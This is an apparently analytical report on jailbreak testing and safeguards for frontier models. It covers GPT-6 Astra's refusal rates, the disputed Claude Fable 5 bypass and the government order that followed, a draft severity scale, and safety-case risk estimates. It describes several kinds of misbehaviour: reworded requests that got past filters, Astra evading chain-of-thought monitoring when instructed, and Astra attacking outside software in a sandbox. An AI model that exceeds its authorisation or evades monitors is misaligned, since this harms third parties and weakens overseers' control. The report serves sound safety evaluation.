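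Moving from ordinary access to Daybreak Blue raised Astra's completion rate from 2.4% to 92% on tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to show that a flaw is real. On authorised attack exercises, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests that went beyond the programme's purpose.

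These figures show that OpenAI can allow some kinds of work without allowing everything. They also show that unverified defenders lose nearly all help with a routine part of their job. Limiting access has one big advantage over a better classifier for keeping dangerous functions from attackers, because someone trying to jailbreak an ordinary account still has to get past the stricter safeguards, however well they imitate a professional.

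### Astra's stronger refusals

OpenAI also put more effort into the model's own refusals, which had been weak. To test them, it switched off the other safeguards and used prompts that attacker models had written to jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI ran the same test on GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model it released on 22 September.

| Share of attacks refused | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
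|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% |
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |

The older models were bound to do badly on prompts designed to beat them, so the table exaggerates Astra's improvement. Some of the improvement is probably real, because OpenAI got half the prompts from an attacker model that it hadn't used to produce Astra's training data. Astra also did better against automated attackers that adapt over several messages, and those differed considerably from the ones in its training. Cybersecurity was Astra's weakest category. It refused 91.5% of attacks there, so about one in twelve would get through if nothing else stopped them.

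OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a second, stricter refusal boundary trained into Astra for users flagged as potentially high risk. On their accounts, the model refuses most of the dual-use cyber work it would normally do, and the monitoring covers a wider context to catch misuse spread over several conversations. This gives OpenAI a useful option between ignoring a suspicious user and banning one, and it means that a wrongly flagged defender loses some help but keeps the account.

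Another new monitor checks Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that it is doing things its user didn't authorise, and can pause or end the task. It mainly addresses harm the model causes on its own, so it can't replace the misuse monitor. OpenAI also found that Astra's chain of thought reveals less about misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and that Astra can sometimes evade chain-of-thought monitoring when instructed to. OpenAI was testing for the model's own misconduct, but the results are a bad sign for any safeguard that depends on reading a model's reasoning.

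### The published tests of Astra's safeguards

The safeguards section of Astra's system card reports no jailbreak test by UK AISI or CAISI. OpenAI's account of the launch therefore contains nothing comparable to UK AISI's findings on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, even though Astra is more dangerous than either model. The institutes may still have tested Astra, since OpenAI may have left results out or may publish them later.

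UK AISI tested how Astra behaves of its own accord by giving it hard cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Nobody tried to get past Astra's refusals, so the results are not evidence of how well it resists jailbreaks.

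OpenAI's reported results come from its own staff and private testers. OpenAI replayed old jailbreaks, tried systematic variations on them and searched automatically for new ones. On ExploitBench, a benchmark of exploit development, neither the previously reported cyber jailbreaks nor the variations produced a successful exploit. The automated search found new jailbreaks that obtained help with developing exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them.

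One part of this search used an estimated 200,000 GPU hours. This figure can't be compared with the 700,000 for GPT-5.6 to judge how thoroughly OpenAI tested each model, because OpenAI counted only the computing by the model under attack, not by the attackers. It also had more efficient attackers by then, including GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find weaknesses.

Four private organisations tested Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A jailbreak had to produce behaviour that the policy forbids, and OpenAI then assessed how much it reduced the model's competence. This is the best outside evidence for Astra's safeguards. The testers could see which stage of the system had blocked an attempt. OpenAI lists the monitor's chain of thought among the things that GPT-5.6's testers received, but doesn't list it for Astra's. It also doesn't say how many hours Astra's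 testers spent. Private testers had worked for over a month on GPT-5.6, a system that UK AISI could break within hours, so private testers' failure to find a jailbreak would be more convincing alongside a government test.

### Do the safeguards raise the cost enough?

One reading of this record is that the cyber safeguards fail. UK AISI broke the safeguards on GPT-5.5 in six hours. It then broke those on GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours, although OpenAI had added activation classifiers and described the system as its most robust yet. The jailbreaks didn't noticeably reduce the model's capabilities, and they worked on long tasks, where attackers were supposed to struggle to repeat a jailbreak turn after turn. OpenAI patched specific attacks, but the institute expected to find more like them. On this reading, a capable group such as a state's hackers should also be able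 to break the safeguards.

OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and holds that its safeguards only need to make finding them take "considerable time and effort". Decent evidence supports this approach. UK AISI's experts had inside information that an ordinary attacker lacks, and the best attack from OpenAI's automated search completed only a tenth of its tasks even before the repairs. An attacker who beat the safeguards would have had a very useful assistant, but GPT-5.6 couldn't produce a complete working attack on well-protected software in OpenAI's tests.

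Finding a universal jailbreak may take a lot of effort, but copying one takes very little. For GPT-5.6, UK AISI's results suggest that both could be easy for a well-informed expert. Account enforcement might make both much harder for everyone else, but OpenAI has not published a test of how far an expert would get on an ordinary account, with bans switched on and no view of the classifiers. Without that test, the claim that jailbreaking is hard enough remains a reasonable guess.

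The evidence against GPT-5.6's safeguards is therefore stronger than the evidence for them, at least when the attacker is skilled and persistent. The safeguards probably stop most casual misuse, and an expert with inside information could be much better at breaking them than an amateur without it. Astra's refusals are clearly better and its most dangerous functions are harder to reach, so UK AISI may not be able to break it as easily.

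The July results still matter for GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI released in September. OpenAI rated both as High in cybersecurity and gave them the same set of safeguards as the GPT-5.6 models. Both refuse more attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and OpenAI has had time to repair the monitoring. But the monitoring has the same basic design as the system in which UK AISI expected to find more universal jailbreaks.

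## Claude Fable 5: a disputed jailbreak and a government order

When UK AISI broke the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, OpenAI made repairs and released both models. By contrast, the US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 three days after its release in June 2026 over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor. Customers lost access for almost three weeks.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had extra safeguards. Mythos 5 had some of them removed and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for trusted organisations that defend important software.

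### A weaker model as the fallback

Fable 5's filters follow the design of Constitutional Classifiers++, in which a probe escalates suspicious exchanges to a text classifier, but they cover more subjects. They screen for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to train a rival model on Claude's answers, and work on building frontier AI systems. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, and the user gets a notice. API developers get a refusal with a reason by default, but they can choose to have flagged requests sent to Opus 4.8 instead.

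A false positive does less harm this way because the user still gets an answer from a slightly weaker model, so Anthropic could set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". An attacker who only just gets past the filter should then reach only this probably harmless material. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' Fable 5 traffic for 30 days so that it could look for attacks spread over many requests.

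The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's early data. An earlier version had flagged 0.05% of queries on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A session can contain many queries, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but the new filters were much stricter. Anthropic warned at launch that they would frustrate some users, and three days later it acknowledged that many had complained.

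How much an attacker loses by getting Opus 4.8 instead depends on the task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models compares Opus 4.8 with Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the cyber safeguards:

| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| Find a flaw that crashes open-source software | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| Write a working exploit for Firefox's JavaScript engine | 88.4% | 8.8% |

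Opus 4.8 is nearly as good as Fable 5 at reproducing known flaws, but it rarely turned a Firefox flaw into a working attack in a test that left out some of the browser's normal protections. A jailbreak of Fable 5 would therefore be most valuable to someone who wants difficult exploits.

### What the testers found before launch

Anthropic's cyber safeguards had thousands of hours of testing before launch, by the company's count, from the US government, UK AISI, private firms and its own staff. The system card's account of the jailbreak tests doesn't name the US government among the testers. It does give results for these:

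| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5's final cyber safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of malicious agent work |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one simple task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
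| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per attempt | 5% of tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About five days on each of two methods | A Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Probably Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not given | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests, no tasks completed |

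Anthropic had expected the classifiers to hold for several days against the best red-teamers. UK AISI needed only hours to get answers to single questions on finding and exploiting flaws. It then extended the jailbreak to agent work, where it sometimes got several malicious steps in a row but could not reliably complete a long task. UK AISI was still working on this when Fable 5 came out, and it warned that the results were interim and that the hours did not measure robustness, because its testers had to adapt their methods to long agent tasks. Comparing these hours with the six that UK AISI spent on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is therefore not a reliable way to rank the two models.

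The launch post's claim that over 1,000 hours of bounty testing found no universal jailbreak is weaker than it sounds. Those hours appear to come from the public bounty, whose participants attacked Opus 4.8, which had the same classifier as Fable 5 but a different probe. Participants also had no API access for automated attacks and couldn't return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block.

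Anthropic's automated attacker could go back and try again, which makes its result more useful. It completed 5% of tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with that model's ordinary safeguards and 73% on Opus 4.7. Anthropic had chosen tasks that weaker models could usually do, so a failure most likely meant the safeguards had worked. The test may still overstate how well Fable 5 resists attacks, because Anthropic had also trained the classifiers on attacks from its own automated red-teamers.

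An outside partner that Anthropic doesn't name tested Fable 5 on single harmful requests using 30 public jailbreaks, and the model complied with none of them. UK AISI used its own attack to get answers to single requests within hours, so resistance to published jailbreaks is weak evidence that a model will resist new ones.

Trajectory Labs' result is perhaps the most worrying. Its testers used a custom program and many attempts to get an exploit for Firefox, the kind of task on which Fable 5's underlying model does ten times better than Opus 4.8. They then spent five days on Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated technique UK AISI had announced in February, and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic doesn't say whether the Firefox attack also worked on Fable 5. If it did, a jailbreak for one kind of task would have given an attacker something other public models could rarely provide.

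### The order of 12 June

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon told senior officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to a Politico story relayed by Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026). Amazon invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, so it had a financial reason to keep quiet. The commentator mtslive, in *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, thinks this made the warning more credible and gives the administration some benefit of the doubt for acting on it. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice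 on security and that it doesn't discuss the details.

The two sides describe the next day differently. Officials said they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company suddenly had 90 minutes to do so and had heard nothing beforehand about a national security threat. Both accounts could be partly true if officials gave the 90-minute ultimatum at the end of a long argument.

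The Commerce Department's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It used export controls, which limit who may receive sensitive technology, to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

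CNAS calls this the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes it as an escalation and advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

The government has said little on the record about its reasons. The directive gave no details of the security concern, but the administration described it as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". According to Semafor, officials also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the same method, though it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised this with the company and that it blocks access from China.

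The general worry was reasonable, because Fable 5 is Mythos 5 behind a filter, and UK AISI found that Mythos 5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. The institute judged that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, and that it was better at this than any publicly available model it had tested. Officials have published no good evidence that a foreign group was using the bypass. If they had such evidence, waiting two weeks for a technical review would have been hard to justify, but telling Anthropic would have been an obvious first step.

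### What Amazon's researchers did

The fullest outside description of the report comes from Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who helped create the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon. Anthropic had privately shown her the report and asked for her opinion. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked for a security review, but it repaired the code when they asked for that instead. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the result into scripts for testing the repairs.

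Moussouris argues that this wasn't a bypass, because defenders find, fix and test flaws in this way every day. Kahn (2026) reports her view slightly differently in Fortune, writing that she found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. More than a hundred security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to Techzine's *'Fix this code'*. The number of signatories is limited evidence about the bypass itself, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

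Anthropic's description changed as it learned more. On 12 June it said it had seen the technique used to identify a small number of minor, already known flaws, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. This code may be what Moussouris describes as test scripts, since a script that checks whether a repair works can be very similar to one that demonstrates an attack. Even so, the later account makes the report sound more serious than the first statement did.

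Whether this counts as a jailbreak depends on what Anthropic meant Fable 5 to refuse. A follow-up post by Anthropic divides cyber work into four groups:

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware, stealing data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, penetration testing, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow much of it, but block a large share for safety |
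| Benign | Debugging, fixing simple or already identified flaws | Allow |

The bypass spans these groups because Anthropic allows requests to fix simple flaws, but Fable 5 has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and demonstrating the attack comes close to writing an exploit. It is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, since Fable 5 refused to review the code and then did much of the same work when the request was worded differently. But Moussouris is right that a developer can't easily remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing code.

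### Narrow or universal

Anthropic mainly argued that the bypass was narrow. In its 30 June post, it divided non-universal jailbreaks into two kinds. Minor jailbreaks work only on requests within the safety margin, or sometimes on ambiguous ones, while narrow harmful jailbreaks obtain a specific kind of dangerous help. Anthropic called the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by then minor.

That description fits what Anthropic says Amazon found. It's much harder to apply to the UK AISI result in Anthropic's system card, which included answers about exploiting flaws and several steps of malicious agent work. Anthropic may have meant only the jailbreaks in the news, or may have already fixed the one UK AISI found, but it doesn't say so.

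Its claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak depends partly on the definition. The launch post defines one as anything that lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. The system card's definition is easier to meet, because a jailbreak only has to unblock most or all cyber tasks at once. UK AISI's jailbreak covered more than one subject but became unreliable on long tasks. CNAS proposes judging these two properties separately, as "universality" (how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on) and "depth" (whether it works for one message, a conversation or a long agent task). On that scheme, UK AISI's jailbreak was probably quite broad but not yet very deep, which is more informative than saying it wasn't universal.

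A red-teamer known as Pliny the Liberator also claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 using several agents, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, which cites SecurityWeek. Anthropic replied that the technique didn't bypass the safety classifiers, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*. These reports leave the dispute unresolved. The fallback makes such claims harder to judge, because a harmful-looking answer may have come from Opus 4.8. Pliny also claimed to have leaked Fable 5's system prompt, but that wouldn't be evidence of a dangerous jailbreak, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts.

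### Are other models a fair comparison?

Anthropic also argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the flaws Amazon had reported. All eight models it tried could produce the demonstration of the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model.

This is a sensible comparison for deciding whether to shut down a product. Removing Fable 5 does little to protect anyone if an attacker can get the same help from a model that is still on sale. US export controls also can't take Kimi K2.7 away from users abroad. The government left Opus 4.8 available too, although Anthropic's automated attacker had completed 57% of its malicious tasks on that model. An official could answer that weak safeguards matter less on a less dangerous model, but would then be conceding that a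 jailbreak should be judged by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities.

However, the comparison covers only the flaws in the report. Some were already public, and the researchers had planted others. If the flaws were easy to find, weaker models would find them too, and their success wouldn't show what else the bypass could obtain from Fable 5. A better test would apply the same technique to difficult work, such as writing Firefox exploits, which Mythos 5 does ten times as often as Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 still refused or failed, Anthropic's argument would be very strong. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but it doesn't describe a test like this.

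In its own red-teaming, Anthropic deliberately gave testers tasks that weaker models could do, and counted a completed task as a failure of Fable 5's safeguards. But for Amazon's report, Anthropic treated weaker models' success as evidence that the failure was harmless. Both uses can be right, because a filter can fail without much damage following. A filter that fails on easy tasks might also fail on hard ones, though, and only testing on hard tasks can rule that out.

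In its comparison, Anthropic also says that the other models "could" find the flaws, but not how many attempts they needed or how much guidance they had. A model that finds a flaw every time is more useful to an attacker than one that finds it once in twenty tries. And Anthropic ran the tests itself while it was trying to get its product back on sale. Its conclusion is still probably right about the specific flaws in the report, because even Haiku 4.5 could write the demonstration.

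The same standard also permits a little more every few months, because each new release raises the level of what is already available. If every developer may allow whatever its competitors' models already do, nobody has to ask whether the whole industry has allowed too much.

### The return on 1 July

Anthropic sent staff to Washington during the suspension. Willison, citing Axios, wrote that Anthropic's head of safeguards was reportedly among those meeting the Commerce Department. On 26 June the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

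In the meantime, Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. In the remaining cases, it says, Fable 5 may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. As with OpenAI's repairs, a high block rate on a known attack is only weak evidence that the classifier will stop the next one. Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts it tested or whether people had tried to adapt the technique to get past the new classifier.

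The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, as Moussouris had predicted. Anthropic lists debugging among the work it doesn't intend to block. It gives no figure for the increase, so readers can't weigh the extra false alarms against the 99%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that users had already found the first version too restrictive.

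Judging by Anthropic's own account, the new classifier may have done very little for security. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, which the company had found could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration. The classifier therefore protects anyone only if the bypass could also have obtained help that Opus 4.8 can't give, a possibility Anthropic played down. It may still have been worth adding, since it closed a known hole with little effort and got the model back to its users. But if Anthropic was right about the bypass, programmers bore most of the burden for a small gain in safety.

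Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but it gives no figures and doesn't describe the tests. If Anthropic's summary is accurate, CAISI thought highly even of the old safeguards, which had led another part of the Commerce Department to act. That would make the order harder to justify as a response to weak safeguards, although officials may have had information that CAISI wasn't asked to assess.

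### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The Fable 5 dispute lasted more than two weeks partly because there was no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Software security has the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* discusses whether AI needs something similar. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version after Fable 5's return. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), the scale focuses on the results of a jailbreak rather than whether one is possible.

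The draft has five levels of Cyber Jailbreak Severity, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor finds the level by scoring the jailbreak on four axes and adding the scores. Anthropic has published its reasoning about Amazon's bypass. The last column below gives unofficial estimates for that bypass on each axis, based on what is publicly known about it.

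| Axis | What raises the score | Amazon's bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets further than with existing tools | Zero on Anthropic's evidence, higher if it also works on difficult flaws |
| Breadth | The technique works on many tasks or targets | Fairly low: several flaws and one demonstration of an exploit |
| Ease of weaponization | Little work or skill with AI turns the technique into an attack | Moderate: a plain request, followed by manual steps |
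| Discoverability | Attackers can easily obtain the technique | Low while the report was confidential, very high after the press described it |

Capability gain is scored first. If it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass belongs at CJS-0 and would hardly need a patch, let alone a recall. If an assessor believed that the technique also worked on difficult flaws, even to a small extent, the other three scores would count too, and the publicity alone would push one of them close to its maximum. The two sides could both use the scale correctly and still end up levels apart because they disagreed about capability gain.

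Stopping at zero is still a sound rule. A government shouldn't take a model away from millions of people because someone found an easy way to get help that is freely available elsewhere. But testing only the examples in a jailbreak report, as Anthropic seems to have done in June, will tend to give too low a score, since researchers often use simple examples to prove a point. Before giving a zero, an assessor should try the technique on the hardest tasks the model can do.

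Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021, to show how the score changes with time. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes nothing else could, the jailbreak would have scored as severe. The same jailbreak with the same answer scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A CVSS base score, by contrast, depends on the properties of a flaw and doesn't fall because other software has the same problem. A jailbreak rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools in the comparison, or it may be misleading within months.

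The level calculated under the draft is a minimum, so assessors can raise it but never lower it. They might raise it if one answer revealed a serious unknown flaw in widely used software, if no quick fix existed, or if the jailbreak could be combined with others. This gives some protection against calculated scores that are too low, but it doesn't help when a developer sincerely believes that a jailbreak of its own product is harmless.

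To address this, CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce a reported jailbreak, try variations of it and test it on models from across the industry before the government responds. A public body would then do the comparison that Anthropic did for itself in June. This seems clearly better than a company grading its own jailbreak or officials acting on the word of a competitor or partner, provided that the testers can finish in days. CNAS's own scale also has four axes: universality, depth, how dangerous the unlocked help is, and how many people could obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. It too gives a low score to help that is already available, so it would not remove the argument about comparisons.

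Fable 5's filters also rely on a comparison between models, because Anthropic wants them to block searches for flaws that other widely available models can't find. A classifier can't easily apply that rule. Nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it, and the user's request looks the same whether the flaw is easy or hard to find. This is partly why Anthropic uses a broad safety margin.

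### Fable 5.1

Anthropic eased the biology filters in August and released Fable 5.1 in September. In that model's system card, Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. If "critical" means the top level of the draft scale, this doesn't rule out a jailbreak rated high. It also differs from June's claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak can fall short of critical if it takes great skill to use, and a narrow one can be critical if it reveals something dangerous enough.

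eWeek reports that only selected US organisations can use Mythos 5.1, another version of the model underlying Fable 5.1. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. The difference is in the model's own behaviour and covers many subjects besides cybersecurity. But if the underlying model refuses a little less reliably, Fable 5.1 depends a little more on its classifiers.

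## From red-teaming results to an estimate of remaining risk

Anthropic's draft severity scale rates jailbreaks that people have already found. Before a release, a developer also has to judge how much harm could come from jailbreaks nobody has found yet, and the evidence is usually a mix of tester hours, block rates and bounty results. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, a UK AISI researcher said that outsiders find the subject hard to follow because the findings conflict. Posts on Twitter make models look very easy to break, while some company papers make them look hard to break.

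UK AISI made two proposals in 2025 for using this evidence to make a decision. In February it published a procedure for evaluating safeguards, and in May an example of the full argument a developer could build from the results.

### Five steps for evaluating safeguards

The procedure in AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* begins with a written requirement. The developer turns a company rule such as "users may not use the model for cyberattacks" into a requirement that its safeguards prevent such use. It should also name the attackers it is considering and state its assumptions. Doing this before testing would settle some disputes about how to interpret the results. For example, OpenAI wants finding a universal jailbreak to take "considerable time and effort", but without a number or a named attacker, the six hours that UK AISI needed for GPT-5.5 could count as a pass or a failure.

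Next, the developer lists its safeguards. System safeguards, such as refusals and classifiers, keep people with access to the model from getting harmful help. Access safeguards, such as identity checks, keep attackers from using the model at all. Maintenance safeguards, such as a bug bounty, keep the other safeguards working as attacks change.

The developer then gathers evidence from red-teaming, fixed sets of test prompts or automated attacks. AISI recommends that outsiders collect some of the evidence or review what the developer has collected. Because new jailbreaks appear after release, the developer also needs a plan for repeating the tests. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan justify the original claim and writes down its reasons. Ideally, it also shows them to outside reviewers and publishes a redacted version.

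These five steps are sensible, but they set no standard for how much evidence is enough. A developer could follow them all and still release a weakly protected model if it had set itself a modest requirement. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the May post that introduced the example argument, covers which measurements matter and what values they should reach for a given level of risk. The institute expected to update the February principles as the field advanced, but its list of publications included no newer edition by the end of September 2026.

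### A safety case for a dangerous model

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at UK AISI, wrote one for an imaginary developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*.

The model in the example could help people do serious harm if it had no safeguards, so the developer has to show that the safeguards keep the expected harm below a threshold. It can't argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous. The attacker has little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks on the project.

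The developer first measures how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers the stages of a harmful project, and they keep it from the team that builds the safeguards. Red-teamers try to get answers to these requests in any order. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer), and the developer records how many requests each tester has got answered after each hour of work. This produces a curve for each tester, which is more informative than a pass or a fail. For example, a curve that stayed flat for weeks and then rose sharply would suggest that the tester had found a universal jailbreak.

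Bans would keep interrupting the testers, so Clymer and colleagues have the developer evaluate bans separately. In the main test, the developer doesn't ban testers but tells them when it would have, and adds the time they would have lost to their totals. A separate red team estimates this time by trying to open new accounts despite the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that testers can't use. OpenAI hasn't published an estimate of the time bans would add for GPT-5, which UK AISI also tested without bans.

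### From hours to expected harm

An hour count doesn't show whether attackers would give up. A jailbreak that takes a month is still worth the trouble if it saves a year. Clymer and colleagues therefore feed the testers' curves into a model of uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gets from AI compared with conventional tools. The basic formula is:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × harm per successful attempt × average chance of success

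The chance of success depends on how long an attacker keeps going, so the average has to cover both patient and impatient people. In symbols:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the harm from a success, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who invests time t, and f(t) describes how many attackers would invest that much. The developer calculates R for a world without the AI model and again for a world with the protected model. The difference is the added risk:

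uplift = R(protected model) − R(no model)

Safeguards enter the calculation as a delay. Clymer and colleagues assume that an attacker asks the same questions as a user of the unprotected model, in the same order, but reaches each point later:

p_protected(t + E) = p_unprotected(t)

E is the total time the attacker has spent evading safeguards up to that point, which comes from the testers' curves.

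The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose ten people a year start a project that takes 20 days with an unprotected model, and anyone who persists to the end has a 2% chance of success. Half of them would persist for 20 days, so the unprotected model leads to 10 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.1 successes a year. Now suppose that safeguards add 40 days of jailbreaking, and that only a tenth of the people would persist for 60 days. The figure falls to 10 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.02. If there would be 0.01 successes a year without any AI model, the safeguards cut the risk added by the model from 0.09 to 0.01 successes a year.

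However, if a fifth of the people would persist for 60 days, the added risk is 0.03, three times as high. Red-teaming can measure the 40 days, but it can't measure how long people who haven't started yet would persist, so the developer has to ask experts to guess, and their guess can affect the estimate as much as the test result does.

The assumption about identical requests is also doubtful. A sensible attacker would probably use the model for whatever it answers easily and look up the rest elsewhere, so the safeguards would cause less delay than the formula implies. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false and recommend choosing values that err towards overstating the risk. They also rightly call the whole thing a toy model and warn that a developer who is too cautious at every step will "cry wolf". Still, using the formula requires a developer to write down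 guesses that a phrase like "sufficiently robust" would hide.

Measurements could replace some of those guesses. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that researchers should measure uplift directly by studying what people can do with a model, since benchmarks and red-teaming leave out the human user. Such studies could improve the estimates of p(t), but they are slow, and short ones have the same limits as OpenAI's hour-long biology quiz.

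### The threshold and the month to react

The developer releases the model only if the estimated added risk is below its threshold. Clymer and colleagues suggest deriving the threshold from the risk levels in the developer's own safety framework, by attaching numbers to words such as "high". The threshold is a weakness of this method because nobody outside the company has agreed to it. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, noted in its review of companies' safety policies that there was no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. A developer that dislikes the result could raise the threshold, so it should at least publish the number before it runs the tests.

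After release, the developer's red team keeps looking for new jailbreaks and also searches social media and black markets for other people's. If the estimated risk is on track to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues chose the month arbitrarily but checked it by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly made every safeguard useless. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices still needed time to finish their projects, so a developer that reacted within one month would have been in time. In *Safeguards in 2025+*, another talk on FAR.AI's website, a UK AISI researcher similarly thought that preventing jailbreaks forever was probably too hard and that finding and fixing them quickly was more realistic.

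This plan only works for slow kinds of harm. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is hard to justify when a few requests or a few days are enough to cause harm, and they leave that problem open. Cyberattacks may often fall into this category. GPT-6 Astra broke into a partly protected browser in little more than a day, so a month would be far too long to leave a jailbreak that released that ability unfixed. The imaginary developer also retrains its safeguards on new jailbreaks every 24 hours, whereas Anthropic has said that its own fixes took longer than it had hoped.

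### Can testers stand in for attackers?

The whole calculation depends on testers being better at jailbreaking than the attackers they represent. Clymer and colleagues support this premise mainly by pointing to how the developer hires and pays testers. It chooses contractors with a record of breaking safeguards, pays them more when they succeed, drops those who do much worse than the rest and makes sure none owns shares in the company. Testers also learn how each answer scored, which a real attacker would not.

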